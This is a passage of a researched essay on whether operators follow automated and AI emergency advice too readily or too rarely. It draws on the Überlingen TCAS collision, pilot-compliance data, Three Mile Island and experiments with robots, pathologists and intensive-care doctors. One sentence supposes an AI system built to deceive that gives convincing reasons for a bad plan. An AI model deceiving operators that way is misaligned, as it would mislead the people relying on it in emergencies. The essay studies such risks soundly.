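TCAS could reverse its advisories if a crew did the opposite of the first one. But to prevent frequent reversals, its designers allowed one only if the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing were descending at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart, so TCAS did not reverse its advisories.

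Either order would probably have prevented the collision if everyone had acted on it alone. The Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet. A simulation that Switzerland cited in its comments on the report showed that the aircraft would also have separated safely if both crews had obeyed TCAS. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. A resolution advisory works best when everyone obeys the same authority.

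Russia disagreed with part of the German account. In a statement printed with the report's appendices, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, it argued that the Tupolev crew could not climb, because the controller had told them there was traffic above them. But the crew received that information about 17 seconds after the order to climb, so it does not explain their original decision. Russia also argued that the Boeing's pilots had heard the controller's instructions to the Tupolev and could have avoided the collision. To do so, they would have had to disregard their own advisory because of something they had overheard, with about half a minute to work out what it meant.

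### What the rules said then, and what they say now

When the controller and TCAS disagreed, the Tupolev crew had no clear rule to follow, because they could not comply with everything in their manual. It called visual lookout and obedience to controllers the most important means of avoiding collisions, described TCAS as "an additional instrument", and listed the response to "climb, climb" as a recommendation. But it also prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory.

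Other documents were little better. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control but told pilots to follow an advisory even against a controller's clearance. The international procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". In 1998 European regulators had published a training leaflet saying that a pilot who receives conflicting orders from a controller and TCAS should follow TCAS. But the leaflet was training guidance from a European body, and the airline was Russian.

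The Boeing's crew had much clearer instructions. Under their company's manual, they had to begin the manoeuvre immediately and never fly the opposite way. Both had practised responding to advisories in a simulator, the captain just the week before. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a course and an examination on TCAS, but they had no simulator training with it, and their airline said they had never received an advisory in flight. According to the FAA, the investigators concluded that each crew followed the procedures it had learned.

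A near miss in Japan had shown the same danger 17 months earlier. On January 31, 2001, a trainee controller confused two Japan Airlines flights and told the wrong one, a Boeing 747, to descend. TCAS ordered the 747 to climb and the other aircraft, a DC-10, to descend. The 747's captain had already begun descending and continued, while the DC-10's crew obeyed TCAS. The aircraft, with 677 people on board, missed each other by little more than 100 metres, and the 747's last evasive dive injured about 100 people. Japanese investigators published their final report on July 12, 2002, eleven days after the collision over Germany.

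The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, clarified the rule in November 2003. BAZL's *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss aviation office, says pilots must comply with an advisory immediately, even if it contradicts air traffic control. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international associations of controllers and pilots, advises controllers to stop giving instructions to a crew that reports an advisory.

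Pilots may disregard an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, for example because the ground is too close, a more urgent alarm has sounded or the aircraft cannot climb fast enough. Even then, the associations warn that pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

A clear rule has not stopped pilots from following a controller instead of TCAS. *TCAS RA Survey*, an article summarising a study of pilots, describes how the crew of a small jet over Switzerland on June 10, 2011 followed a controller's clearance to descend while TCAS was ordering them to climb. They passed an Airbus 50 feet apart vertically and 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally. Both pilots were experienced managers at their company, whose procedures required them to follow the TCAS advisory. The investigators could not explain why they had not.

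### How often pilots obey

Wildfire fatality reports leave out orders that crews followed or refused without harm. Researchers can count such cases for resolution advisories, because aircraft transponders report advisories to radar stations on the ground. Michalski and Drozdowski studied 12 months of recordings from the busiest part of European airspace in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022), written for Eurocontrol, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic. The recordings covered more than nine million flight hours and contained 1,256 first advisories, or roughly one for every 7,000 hours.

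The researchers excluded advisories that lasted less than eight seconds, which left 1,176. They could not score 144 of these because the radar messages did not include the vertical speed limits that TCAS had set. They then judged the pilots' responses by two methods, which gave very different results.

| Response after eight seconds | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correctly | 391 (38%) | 492 (55%) |
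| Too weak, or no response | 247 (24%) | 358 (40%) |
| Opposite | 348 (34%) | 9 (1%) |
| Excessive | 46 (4%) | 35 (4%) |
| Total scored | 1,032 | 894 |

Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed the advisory required. Method B also accounts for how fast the aircraft was climbing or descending at the start. It assumes five seconds for the pilot to react and then three seconds of moderate acceleration, which can change the vertical speed by about 1,450 feet per minute.

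Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,500 feet per minute when TCAS orders the crew to level off. Eight seconds later, a pilot who reacted normally may still be climbing at more than 1,000 feet per minute. Method A can count this as flying the opposite way, while Method B counts it as following the order because the climb has slowed as much as anyone could expect. Of the 348 responses counted as "opposite" under Method A, 315 were to orders to level off.

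The 34% therefore does not show that a third of pilots do what the Tupolev crew did. Michalski and Drozdowski themselves think Method A may count too many opposite responses, but they want data recorded on board aircraft to settle the question.

Published summaries of this research seem to disagree mostly because they use different versions or methods. IFATCA gives the Method A figures, in which pilots followed 38% of advisories and did the opposite in 34%. FlightGlobal's figure of 33% for opposite responses comes from the first edition, which the researchers later corrected for duplicate encounters and rounding errors. Airbus writes that pilots fail to follow more than 40% of advisories correctly, which is close to Method B's 45% and to Method A's result when the researchers waited 12 seconds instead of eight.

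The results from Method B are still concerning, because pilots correctly followed orders to climb or descend, the kind both crews received over Überlingen, much less often than orders to level off. They correctly followed 85 of 270 orders to climb or descend, or 31%. The rate was 38% when the aircraft was already moving in the required direction and 31% when it was moving the other way. When the aircraft was flying level, pilots followed only 2 of 38, and in 24 of the 38 the radar showed no response. These numbers are small, but they suggest that crews are least likely to react when nothing in the flight so far has given them a reason to change height.

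The researchers did not study why pilots failed to comply, and they describe their data as "not well placed" to show directly whether safety suffered. In 38 close encounters they examined that involved orders to climb or descend, the aircraft passed on average about 450 feet apart vertically when the pilot followed the order, 310 feet when the response was too weak and 230 feet when it was classed as opposite under Method A. This pattern would be expected if obedience helps, but only five of the 38 pilots had followed the order.

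When TCAS ordered climbing aircraft to level off, those whose pilots supposedly did the opposite passed furthest from the other aircraft. This does not mean that disobeying is safe, because TCAS often gives this order when two aircraft are quickly approaching neighbouring levels and their crews already intend to stop 1,000 feet apart.

### Why pilots say they did not comply

*TCAS RA Survey* asked pilots why they had not followed advisories. It received 3,800 voluntary responses from 90 countries about the five years to 2017, and estimated that pilots had not followed about 11% of advisories. The most common reason, given in 45% of these cases, was that the pilots had seen the other aircraft and decided to rely on their eyes. In another 15% the advisory ended before they could respond, and in 11% they were close to the ground. The study judged that about 38% of the reasons might be legitimate,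 but did not count seeing the other aircraft among them.

The 11% is far below the radar figures, partly because the two measure different things. A pilot who starts to climb too slowly will probably remember obeying, but Michalski and Drozdowski would record a weak response. Pilots may also be unaware of their mistakes or reluctant to report them.

Pilots can check a TCAS order independently by looking out of the window, but this check is unreliable. The Tupolev's crew had seen the Boeing nearly a minute before the collision, but the BFU concluded that nobody could safely judge its height or path by eye in the dark. By day, a pilot may be watching the wrong aircraft. Even a pilot watching the right one can't see what order its crew has received.

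### Three Mile Island: switching off the right response

In a nuclear control room, emergency equipment often acts first, and the operators then decide whether to let it continue. At the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979, the operators made the wrong decision. A relief valve had stuck open after a fairly minor fault, and cooling water was escaping from the reactor. About two minutes into the accident, pumps automatically began injecting emergency cooling water.

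The operators did not know about the leak. A panel light seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the electrical signal holding it open had stopped. They also saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. They had been trained never to let this tank fill completely, and within a few minutes they shut down one pump and greatly reduced the flow from another. Steam forming in the system was helping to push up the level in the tank even though the reactor was losing water, and about half of the core melted.

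The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident concluded that it would have remained a minor incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. It also criticised their training, their instructions and the design of the control room. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cut back emergency cooling in much the same way in 1977, but their reactor was at low power and was not damaged. Engineers wrote warnings afterwards, but these did not reach the staff at Three Mile Island.

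Like the smokejumpers who ran for the ridge at Mann Gulch, the operators applied a rule they had learned well to a situation it did not fit. But they had more than two hours before anyone closed off the leaking valve. The extra time did not help much because they kept reading new data as signs of too much water in the system. They also misjudged which mistake would be worse. Overfilling the system could have damaged equipment, but too little water could destroy the core.

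Before the accident, emergency procedures generally required operators to work out what had gone wrong, such as a broken pipe, and then open the instructions for that event. A wrong diagnosis led them to the wrong instructions. US regulators later required plants to adopt symptom-based procedures, which start from what operators can measure. Operators check whether the nuclear reaction is shut down, whether the core is cool enough, and whether the heat can get out. If the core is too hot, they restore cooling first and look for the cause later.

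The newer procedures also specify when operators may stop emergency cooling. Several readings together must show that the reactor has enough water, that the water is safely below its boiling point and that the plant can remove heat. A high level in the pressuriser is no longer enough. Operators can still overrule the automatic response, but only under conditions that engineers worked out beforehand, without time pressure. The method depends on working instruments and on engineers knowing in advance which few functions keep a reactor safe.

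### Machines that act for themselves

Some designers have responded to slow or mistaken reactions by letting the equipment carry out the manoeuvre. Airbus offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and to the guidance on the pilot's display. If the autopilot is on, the autopilot flies the advisory. IFATCA advises pilots who have this function to leave the autopilot connected and watch closely. The function should help most with the weak responses, which made up 31% of the total under Method B. It can't prevent a deliberate refusal, because the pilots can still disconnect the autopilot. Another Airbus function reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace.

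Some fighter aircraft go further and can take over from the pilot. Since 2014 the US Air Force has used an automatic ground-collision avoidance system on F-16s. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If the pilot has almost no time left to avoid the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. In 2016 it rescued a student pilot over Arizona who had lost consciousness in a hard turn.

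Its designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot's work, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because pilots who expected needless interventions would switch the system off. The late timing also makes the decision easier, because a conscious pilot would normally have pulled up already, and the pilot will almost certainly die if nobody pulls up.

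Automatic action is dangerous when it is based on faulty information. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down by itself, and the original version relied on a single sensor for each activation. Faulty readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. The crews tried to counteract it but lost control, and 346 people died. Boeing had left the software out of its pilot manuals, so the first crew did not know it existed.

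### What earned these machines obedience

TCAS can give only a small set of orders, all about vertical speed, so crews can practise every one in a simulator. But the pilot survey found that airlines' training covered some of the rarer ones, such as those that require crossing the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30% of the time.

TCAS also had a long period of development and use, and pilots who obey it today rely partly on corrections that followed earlier failures. The FAA dates the earliest version to the 1980s, and the United States made the equipment compulsory in 1993, seven years before Europe did. The Überlingen collision still exposed a weakness in the reversal logic, and engineers changed a later version so that TCAS can more readily reverse an order when both aircraft are climbing or descending together.

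The exceptions are few enough for pilots to learn. They know that a warning about the ground takes priority over an order to descend, and that after an engine failure they may switch TCAS to a mode that warns of traffic but gives no orders. Pilots sometimes select this mode by mistake. In a 14-day sample, Michalski and Drozdowski found it in use on 696 of 122,068 airline flights, and they think crew error explains most of these cases.

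A TCAS advisory is also evidence that the controller's plan has gone wrong, because TCAS issues one only when the normal methods of keeping aircraft apart have failed or are about to fail. Its information is usually newer than the controller's, too. TCAS repeats its calculation every second, while the Zurich controller's radar picture changed about every 12 seconds. When he told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was at 36,000 feet, it had already descended several hundred feet, but his screen did not yet show this.

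Few AI systems that propose emergency actions share these advantages. When a system can invent new orders, operators cannot rehearse them all, and designers cannot list every exception in advance. Regulators could still impose a standing rule that operators obey the system, but they would have much less evidence that the rule was safe. Pilots do not always comply with TCAS, which suggests that operators would not always follow such a rule either.

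## Do people follow AI advice too readily or too rarely in an emergency?

For *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology staged a fire to test whether people would follow a robot out of a building. All 26 participants did, although the same robot had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier. One of the researchers, Wagner, still held in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024) that people rely on robots when they should not.

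Yet when the same group simulated emergencies on a computer, about half of the people in one experiment and three quarters in another refused to follow a robot that had made one mistake. Airline pilots also often respond too weakly to cockpit orders. Volunteers do follow machines too readily in some conditions, but researchers have hardly tested whether a trained crew would refuse an unfamiliar proposal that was correct.

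### The robot in the smoke

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes an experiment with 26 volunteers, mostly students, who did not know what the study was about. They followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. It took 13 people straight to the room, but led the other 13 into the wrong room first and circled twice.

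While the conference room door was closed, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit up in red. It pointed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had come in through.

The researchers then gave people stronger reasons not to follow the robot. With several more volunteers, the robot stopped moving on the way to the room and an experimenter said it had broken down, but the volunteers still followed it in the emergency. With six others, the robot pointed to a dark room that was blocked by furniture and had no visible exit. Most of the six did not leave the way they had come, and some went where the robot pointed.

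The first 26 people may not have relied too much on the robot, because its advice may not have been wrong. The back exit was a real exit, and the familiar way out lay down the hallway that the researchers had filled with smoke. The main experiment shows that people followed the robot despite its recent poor performance, which is different from showing that they relied on it too much. Only the six people the robot sent towards the dark room received clearly bad directions.

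The samples are also small. If one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had just got lost, there would still be about a 5.5% chance that all 13 people in a group would follow it (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055).

### Why did people in simulations stop following?

The result surprised the researchers because people in their simulations had behaved differently. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner ran almost the same scenario in a virtual office. Online volunteers followed a robot to a meeting room, read that a fire alarm had gone off, and had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about as far away.

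In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) gave people two virtual mazes and let them choose before each one whether to use a robot guide. In one version, people earned a bonus of up to a dollar for speed. In the other, they would "survive" only if they got out within 60 seconds. The table shows how many people followed the robot after it had guided them well or badly. Its maze figures cover only people who had used the robot in the first maze.

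| Setting | Followed after good guidance | Followed after poor guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Real building with smoke | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Virtual office, imagined fire | 71% of 56 | 24% of 58 |
| Virtual maze, imagined emergency | 29 of 30 | 31 of 60 |
| Virtual maze, cash bonus | 25 of 30 | 42 of 60 |

When the robot in the virtual office apologised or promised to do better during the emergency, about as many people followed it as followed a robot that had made no mistake. The same statements had no measurable effect when the robot made them straight after its detour. A machine can therefore lose most of its followers after one mistake and regain them with a well-timed apology or promise, without any evidence that it has improved.

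In *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, the slides for a talk, Wagner suggests that the real building and the simulations gave different results because a screen may not capture the "visceral" side of trust. The Georgia Tech team also suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" to people who were short of time. But the robot in the virtual office also carried emergency signs, and people there were watching a countdown. If authority made the difference, it must have depended on the robot being physically present.

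Real danger may not explain why volunteers in the real building followed the robot. In the mazes, 85% of people chose the robot at first when only a bonus was at stake, but only 70% did when they had to imagine dying. Many of them wrote that they did not want to trust a machine with their lives, though the robot also looked different in the two versions. If smoke makes danger feel greater, it should have made people warier of the robot. The volunteers in the real building also rated the emergency low for realism, so many of them may not have felt in danger. They had already spent the session following the robot because the researchers asked them to, and they may have just carried on.

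The two settings also gave people different alternatives to following the robot. Few people in the real building noticed the exit sign, because they were watching the robot, and the route they knew led through smoke. In the virtual office the sign was in plain view, and across all versions of that experiment, 126 of the 149 people who did not follow the robot took the marked exit nearby. People should need less confidence in a guide when they can see no good alternative, so both groups may have behaved sensibly. This seems the simplest explanation, but nobody has tested it by changing one feature at a time.

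*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) reports that the group's work had left many factors unexplored and that running such experiments in person was "a daunting task". A Penn State research project, described in *CAREER* and running until May 2027, is still trying to establish what leads people to trust a robot too much.

### Crowds, and robots that keep out of the way

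Evacuees usually have other people to follow. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation in which a robot that had already taken a poor route pointed one way while a crowd ran the other. About 12% of people followed the robot and 78% followed the crowd, although a brief message from the robot could raise its share to as much as 44%. The two exits were equally far away, so neither choice was a mistake. Still, the result suggests that people may reject sound advice when they see colleagues ignoring it. This may have happened at Mann Gulch, when the men at the back of the line saw others run past Dodge.

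Researchers have since done little to repeat the original experiment with real people. For *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues ran a physical evacuation, but it involved only 14 people, and they used the video to predict how evacuees move.

Worry about overtrust has led some robot designers to give up on using robots as guides. Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026), in *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, argue that legal liability and problems of trust largely rule out robot guides, and instead studied how robots should get out of people's way. In a virtual hotel corridor, their 56 participants preferred robots that pulled aside to robots that took the shortest path to the exit. Giving no directions removes the risk of misleading people, but it leaves those heading for a blocked exit without help from the robot.

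People sometimes comply with a machine even when they suspect that something is wrong with it. Wagner's slides summarise an experiment by Booth and colleagues (2017) in which a robot asked students to let it into a secure building. Of the 15 students who said afterwards that they had considered it might be carrying a bomb, 13 had let it in. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), participants judged cases in which a home healthcare robot contradicted a person's memory. Many who suspected a malfunction or outside interference were still likely to follow the robot. The researchers call this overtrust and suggest mental laziness as one cause. But following a robot that may be faulty can be reasonable if the person's memory seems even less reliable. The students had no similar reason to comply, since they could have kept the door shut without losing anything.

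### Measuring both errors

To measure overreliance and underreliance, researchers must know which advice was right, and they must give people some of each kind. The two rates are

overreliance = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice given

underreliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice given.

Suppose two crews each receive 100 proposals, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and each crew follows 75.

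| | First crew | Second crew |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals followed | 70 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Wrong proposals followed | 5 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Underreliance | 12.5% | 25% |
| Overreliance | 25% | 75% |
| Good decisions | 85 | 65 |

Both crews comply with three quarters of the proposals, but the second crew follows right and wrong proposals equally often, so it cannot tell them apart. If it trusted the system more, it would reject fewer right proposals but follow more wrong ones. Trusting the system less would have the opposite effect.

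*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews research on this ability to tell right advice from wrong, which it calls appropriate reliance. Only 22 studies since 2018 met the review's criteria and measured appropriate reliance by what people did, and they did not all use the same measure. Researchers often ask people how much they trust a system instead, which is a poor substitute. In the maze experiment with the cash bonus, for example, half of the people who had received bad guidance from the robot lost their trust in it, but most of the group used it again, some out of curiosity.

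In 20 of the 22 studies, people first decided alone, then saw the advice and decided again. This separates people whom the advice persuaded from those who already agreed with it. An operator with a minute left may not have time to form an opinion before seeing the advice.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people who work in pathology to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Twenty-five were pathologists, and 15 of the 28 had more than 15 years of experience. Each person judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same images with a real AI system's estimate on the screen. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images each time. The system was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

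The researchers measured how far people moved towards the AI system. If *I* is a person's first estimate, *A* the system's estimate and *F* the final one, then

reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|).

Someone who first estimates 20%, sees the system's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% scores 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5. A score of 0 means ignoring the system's estimate, and 1 means adopting it. The average score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

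The measure does not record whether people moved toward the system's estimate or away from it, a flaw Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. A person who moves from 20% to 10%, away from the system's 40%, still scores 10 / (30 + 10), or 0.25. People rarely give the same estimate after two weeks, and if a countdown makes their estimates more erratic, it could raise the score without making anyone rely on the system more. But in a second analysis that accounts for direction, the system's estimate had a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, so time pressure probably did make people rely on the system slightly more.

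People relied on the AI system more when hurried, which was not necessarily a mistake, because it seemed to help them at least as much as when they had time. Working alone, they were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points when they had time and 15.3 when they did not. With the AI system, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2.

The results are worse when measured by decisions. A common kind of genetic test needs a sample with about 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted how often people's estimates fell on the wrong side of that threshold. In 560 judgements with the AI system, it led people from a wrong answer to a right one 29 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 38 times. The average estimate can improve even when more answers cross the threshold in the wrong direction than in the right one. The count of wrong answers is a closer comparison for an emergency proposal than the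 average estimate, since operators must either carry out the action or not.

The 38 harmful reversals make up about 7% of all judgements, and the countdown did not change that share. The overreliance rate would be higher, because it is a share of only the cases in which the system was wrong. When people made a harmful reversal, their estimates were further from the truth under the countdown (27.8 points, against 19.4 without it), though this comparison rests on 19 cases in each condition.

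Earlier research is also mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people depended more on automation when time was short and another in which they depended on it less.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Overreliance can also begin before a person weighs the advice, if seeing the advice makes them less aware of how little they know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

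In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without the AI system and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In another, people with access to the system got 10% of the questions right, with an average confidence of 76 out of 100, while people without it got 28% right, with an average confidence of 30. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it, with the share of declined answers falling from 35% to 1%.

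Financial incentives helped a little. When people gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, they consulted the AI system less and got more answers right. In the experiment that reminded them of the stakes before every question, people with access to the AI system declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, but people without access declined 41% of the time.

These experiments can show overreliance but not underreliance, because there was almost no good advice to reject. Someone who ignored the system every time would have seemed to have good judgment. Operators also cannot decline in the way participants could, so the finding about confidence may matter more to them. An operator who is sure of an answer has less reason to check a second instrument, even if there is time.

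Time pressure and danger may also have opposite effects on how much people rely on AI. A deadline made the pathologists rely on AI advice slightly more, but higher stakes made the film volunteers seek it less, and imagined danger made people less willing to use the robot in the maze. These effects can't be added together because each comes from a different task, and no experiment combined a short deadline with a serious risk to anyone.

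### Crews who fall back on training

Unlike most of these participants, trained crews already have a practised response. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 ambulance clinicians in the United States, who described tunnel vision and "falling to the level of training" under acute stress. Hou and colleagues connect this with an earlier simulation of a heart emergency, in which highly stressed paramedics still carried out the well-rehearsed items on a checklist but communicated less well, remembered less of the case and received lower ratings overall.

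If stress leaves rehearsed actions intact and weakens most other things, people under stress are less likely to follow an unfamiliar proposal. The smokejumpers who ran for the ridge had this problem, unlike volunteers answering questions about films. Experience also seems to reduce reliance on advice, even without much stress. In the pathology study, reliance on the AI system was about 0.06 lower for each step up a four-step scale of experience. Trained crews may therefore be more prone to underreliance than the laboratory results suggest, which is consistent with airline pilots correctly following only 31% of orders to climb or descend.

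This is an inference from indirect evidence. The ambulance clinicians worried that AI systems would be unreliable, miss the context of a case and reduce their professional autonomy, but what people say in interviews that they expect to do may differ from what they would do. Hou and colleagues also cite contrary research, in which people relied more on an AI system when they had less time to look at the case before seeing its advice.

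### How far the results carry over

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and the most common topics were education, business and leisure. Novices may be right to follow an AI system because their own judgement is poor, whereas operators give up much more by setting theirs aside. The pathologists are the closest match to operators in expertise, but wrong estimates in the experiment harmed no patients, and the time pressure came from a countdown rather than an emergency.

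The largest gap in these experiments is that none tested an action that experienced people would consider wrong but that would have saved lives. That case matters most for deciding whether crews refuse too often. The film volunteers got answers that were nearly always wrong. The pathologists got numbers that might have surprised them but did not require them to do anything new. The people in the smoke were told to use an unfamiliar exit, which comes closest to a strange order, but the researchers could not score that advice as right because there was no fire.

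An experiment in an electricity control room simulator could test whether operators follow AI advice too readily or too rarely. Qualified operators would first work with an AI system on routine problems for several weeks. Each would then face one simulated emergency in which the system proposed a randomly assigned action, either familiar or unfamiliar and either sound or unsound. Some operators would have one minute to respond and others ten. To determine which proposals were sound, the organisers would simulate every case both with the proposed action and with the fallback that operators choose when they have no AI system.

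The weeks of routine work are necessary because people change as they use a system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of such systems accounted for this. They propose starting the advice at different times for different people and withdrawing it from some. In a control room, that would show whether long use makes operators more willing to accept an unfamiliar proposal, and whether their fallback gets worse once they are used to help.

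Each operator could face only one strange proposal, since a second would be less surprising. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 50% refusal rate from a 30% rate would take about 93 operators per group. Testing sound and unsound strange proposals under both time limits would require four groups, or more than 370 operators, so several companies would have to take part.

The most useful result would be a comparison of how often operators refuse sound and unsound unfamiliar proposals. If they refused half of each, they would be reacting to an action's unfamiliarity rather than its merits. Urging them to trust the system more would then save people in some emergencies and harm people in others, and they would need a better way to tell sound proposals from unsound ones.

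## What can an explanation or a quick check add when there is little time?

An AI system can help operators judge an unfamiliar proposal by giving a reason, such as "this will take load off the northern line". It can also make a prediction they can check against what happens, such as "the northern line will pass its limit within two minutes". Or it can offer a result they can test themselves, for example by running the proposed action through a separate simulator.

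An explanation or a quick check, like agreement from a second system, helps only to the extent that it distinguishes sound proposals from unsound ones. In the earlier example, the odds that the strange order was sound were 1.9 to 1. If the source gives a convincing reason equally often for sound and unsound orders, the reason leaves those odds unchanged, though the operator probably feels surer. If the reason makes predictions that come true three times as often when the order is sound, a correct prediction triples the odds. If 95% of sound orders and only 10% of unsound ones pass a test, passing it raises the original odds to 18 to 1, so *q*, the probability that the order is sound, rises from 0.66 to 0.95.

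These rates are invented, but the ranking is probably right in general. A program that writes well can give a convincing reason for a bad plan, and one built to deceive would do so on purpose, but it cannot make a power line overload at the time it predicted.

A correct prediction may confirm the diagnosis without showing that the action will work. Dodge could have correctly predicted that the fire would arrive within 30 seconds even if the ashes had offered no protection. A correct prediction about the action's effects is better evidence, but operators usually have to start the action to check it.

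A reason can justify trust when the listener can check it against something he already knows. For example, a smokejumper who had seen burned ground could accept that "burned grass can't burn again" without trusting Dodge.

### Explanations in intensive care

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues at Imperial College London tested AI explanations on doctors who treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors give these patients fluids and vasopressors, but nobody knows the best dose for each patient. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), 86 intensive-care doctors each saw 16 cases on a computer. In some cases they also saw an AI system's recommended doses, with or without a list of the patient data that had most influenced the recommendation.

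The recommendation alone shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, compared with 85 when it came with an explanation. Doctors spent about 80 seconds on a case either way. Those who called the explanations useful were no more likely to follow the explained advice. Several doctors said the listed factors did not seem physiologically plausible. This is a particular problem for unfamiliar proposals, because a system that has found a pattern unknown to doctors may give a true reason that sounds wrong.

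In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients, the doctors chose doses, then read the AI recommendation and said whether they would stop a machine that was about to follow it automatically. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made two of the six unsafe.

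Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, an overreliance rate of 17%. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones, which is the underreliance rate. Festor and colleagues also report 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure includes doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion, and an operator with a minute left may have nobody to ask.

The explanations probably did not produce this result. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed the gaze of the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses worked. Their eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. The screen also showed four kinds of explanation, including the predicted effect on the patient's risk of death, and the doctors looked at these about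 equally often whether the advice was safe or unsafe. With only 19 doctors, the experiment could have missed a real difference. Festor and colleagues add that the doctors did not look back at the chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice, though they had examined the patient only minutes before.

The doctors did well at rejecting bad advice, but the experiment made that fairly easy. The unsafe recommendations were all extreme doses and no extreme dose was correct, so a doctor who rejected everything unusual would have caught them all. A system that outperforms doctors will sometimes recommend something they would not have done, and they must then tell its better ideas from its mistakes. Festor and colleagues recognise this difficulty and call it the "mysterious oracle dilemma". The doctors in the experiment also had no time limit and took more than five minutes per patient.

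A larger experiment also found that explanations did not help clinicians recognise an AI system's bias. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure, and a biased system that gave explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points.

### Explanations that make checking easier

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 members of the public checked answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third read another AI system's explanation of the answer. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the groups' average acceptance and accuracy.

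| What people saw | Time per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 72% | 26% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 65% | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 87% | 60% | 2% |

The explanation saved about 20 seconds but more than doubled overreliance. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 81% with the explanation and 86% with the full article, because most answers were right and accepting nearly all of them led to few errors. The researchers had told the explaining system to justify each answer, so a system free to disagree might have done less harm. Still, people who read the paragraphs, which came from the article itself, were the least likely to accept a wrong answer.

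Some explanations reduced overreliance on an AI system in a set of maze experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people which of four exits a maze led to. An AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Highlighting the system's route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. A written list of turns ("left, up, right") did not help, although it contained the same route.

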